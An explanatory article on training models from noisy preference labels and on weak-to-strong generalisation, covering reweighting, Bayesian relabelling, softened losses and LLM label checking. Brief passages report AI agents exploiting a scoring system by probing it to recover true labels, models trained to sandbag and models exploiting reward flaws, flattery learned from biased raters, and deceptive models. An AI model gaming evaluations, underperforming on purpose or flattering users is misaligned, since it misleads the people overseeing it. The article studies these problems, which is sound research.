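In preference data, a person or model has labeled which of two replies is better. Developers train a reward model on these labels, then train a chatbot to get high scores from it. A wrong label therefore affects what the chatbot learns to say.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic tested ways of training a 4-billion-parameter student on preference labels from a 0.5-billion-parameter supervisor. They measured how much of the performance gap between the supervisor and a student trained on correct labels each method recovered. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, the best of which recovered 23%. A team of AI agents reached 97% in five days. Several of the agents' methods use disagreement between the supervisor's label and the student.

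| What the method does with a doubtful label | Gap recovered |
|---|---|
| Gives it much less weight if a signal from the student's hidden layers disagrees, then fine-tunes for consistent answers | 93% |
| Replaces it with an estimated probability that each reply is better | 78% |
| Drops the half of the examples whose labels fit the student's internal features worst | 75% |

These methods differ in other ways, so the figures can't be used to rank the three treatments. The figures may also be too high, because the agents could submit predictions to the scoring system without limit. The agents also found ways to exploit the scoring system, including working out true labels by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score.

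The method that replaces labels uses Bayes' rule. It estimates two rates for each pair, from features such as the supervisor's confidence. Suppose the supervisor prefers reply A, and that for pairs like this it prefers A 70% of the time when A is better and 40% of the time when B is better. If the student initially gives A a 20% chance of being better, the new probability is

(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 0.30

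The label in effect flips to B. With a more reliable supervisor, whose rates are 95% and 5%, the probability of A would be 0.83 and the label would stay A. This calculation amounts to using a transition matrix whose entries vary from one example to the next.

Wen and colleagues also tried the method on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, with their production training system. Accuracy rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The base model's preferences were too weak to correct many labels. In the example, a student with no preference would start at 50%, the result would be 0.64, and the supervisor's choice would stand. The researchers suspect a better way of eliciting the model's preferences would have helped.

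A simpler treatment softens every label by the same amount. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation*, use a version of DPO that assumes a small probability ε that each comparison is the wrong way round. If p is the probability that the model's scores imply for the recorded choice, the loss is

−(1 − ε) × log p − ε × log(1 − p)

This loss is lowest when p, the model's probability for the recorded choice, equals 1 − ε. With ε = 0.1, training raises p up to 90% and lowers it if it goes higher. But when p is 20%, softening reduces the push towards the recorded choice only from 0.8 to 0.7. Softening therefore limits the damage from a wrong label, but training still moves the model towards that label.

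### Language models as label checkers

Even random label errors can do a lot of harm in fine-tuning. In *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*, flipping 40% of the labels on a set of reviews lowered accuracy from 94.4% to 57.7% for the small Qwen2 model and from 94.1% to 85.1% for the larger Llama-2. Typing errors in the reviews changed accuracy by less than a percentage point.

A language model can help detect label errors by labelling the data itself. An earlier method, LAFT, prompts ChatGPT for a label and an explanation, then sorts examples into clean, ambiguous and noisy groups based on ChatGPT's agreement with the given label. It uses a different training strategy for each group.

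How often a language model is right when it disagrees with a label depends on the task. In the audit by Ansari and colleagues, which used questions with definite answers, physicists attributed 63% of the apparent errors to the question or reference answer. For the chatbot preferences that Gemini reviewed, only other language models checked its judgments, and Gemini also rejected many randomly chosen pairs. Either the dataset contains many mistakes or Gemini's preferences often differ from the labellers', and the review can't show which.

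### Systematic errors and uncooperative students

People's mistakes can follow rules that are easy to learn. If raters tend to prefer replies that agree with them, flattery is a simple way for a model to reduce its loss. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes this as the type of error that a student is likely to adopt, although students avoid some of their teachers' mistakes. It proposes including a description of the evaluator and their flaws in each training prompt, then replacing it with a description of an ideal evaluator when the model is in use.

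The student's training data may have the same bias as the supervisor. If foxes usually appear in snow in both the supervisor's and the student's training photographs, little in the student's data will lead it to reject the supervisor's rule that snow means fox. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) analyzes theoretically when students fail in this way and proposes a remedy.

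The students discussed so far gave their best answers. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* covers models that researchers had trained to underperform on maths, science and programming problems. Fine-tuning on a weaker model's solutions, followed by reinforcement learning, reliably restored their performance. When the supervisor was much weaker, fine-tuning alone was not enough, and reinforcement learning alone almost always led the model to exploit flaws in the reward. The combined method worked only if the model couldn't tell training from deployment.

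Burns and colleagues' alignment plan assumes that pretrained models are not deceptive. If a model is deceptive, a confidence loss could do harm, because it gives up to three quarters of the weight to the model's own answer, which may be deliberately wrong.

### Who is right about a preference

Suppose a user compares two replies to a business plan and prefers the one that praises it. A reward model trained on many such comparisons gives the frank one a higher score. Perhaps the reward model has learned from other comparisons that people value honest advice, and this user chose hastily. Or perhaps the user wanted encouragement, and the reward model's score contradicts a judgement it was meant to learn.

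The evidence for trusting the model over its labels comes from tasks with known correct answers, where student models are often more accurate than their supervisors. People with little time sometimes prefer a model's answer to a human one. A model that copied all of its supervisors' mistakes would also poorly reflect what they want.

However, the preference experiments don't show that models make better judgements than people. In Burns and colleagues' reward modelling, the true labels were human comparisons, and the weak labels came from a small model trained on them. A student outperformed its supervisor by agreeing with people more often, and disagreeing with them, even for good reasons, would have lowered its score.

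There may also be no separate true class to appeal to. If 60% of people prefer reply A and 40% prefer reply B, neither group is wrong. A model trained on many such comparisons would ideally give A a probability of 0.6. But suppose the weak label is 0.6 and the confidence loss treats A as the student's answer. With α = 0.75, the target for A becomes

0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.90

Training would turn a divided opinion into near agreement.

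When people disagree about a label, one solution is to train the student to predict a distribution over possible divisions of opinion, as Cui and colleagues do, using several weak models to stand in for the people who disagree. Another is to define the true label as an average judgement. *Generalizable Video Quality Assessment via Weak-to-Strong Learning* (Cao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares models' scores for video quality with human ratings. Students trained on weaker models' scores did about as well as their teachers on familiar kinds of video and about 6% better on unfamiliar ones. A subjective task can therefore have a stable target if everyone accepts the average rating as the true label.

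Averaging ratings is easier to accept for video quality than for moral or political questions, where the result depends on whose ratings are included. When the label records a single user's choice between replies, the best check may be to ask the user again, with more time and without revealing which reply the model preferred. A user who still chooses the reply that offers praise has given a considered answer, and changing the label would make the data less accurate.
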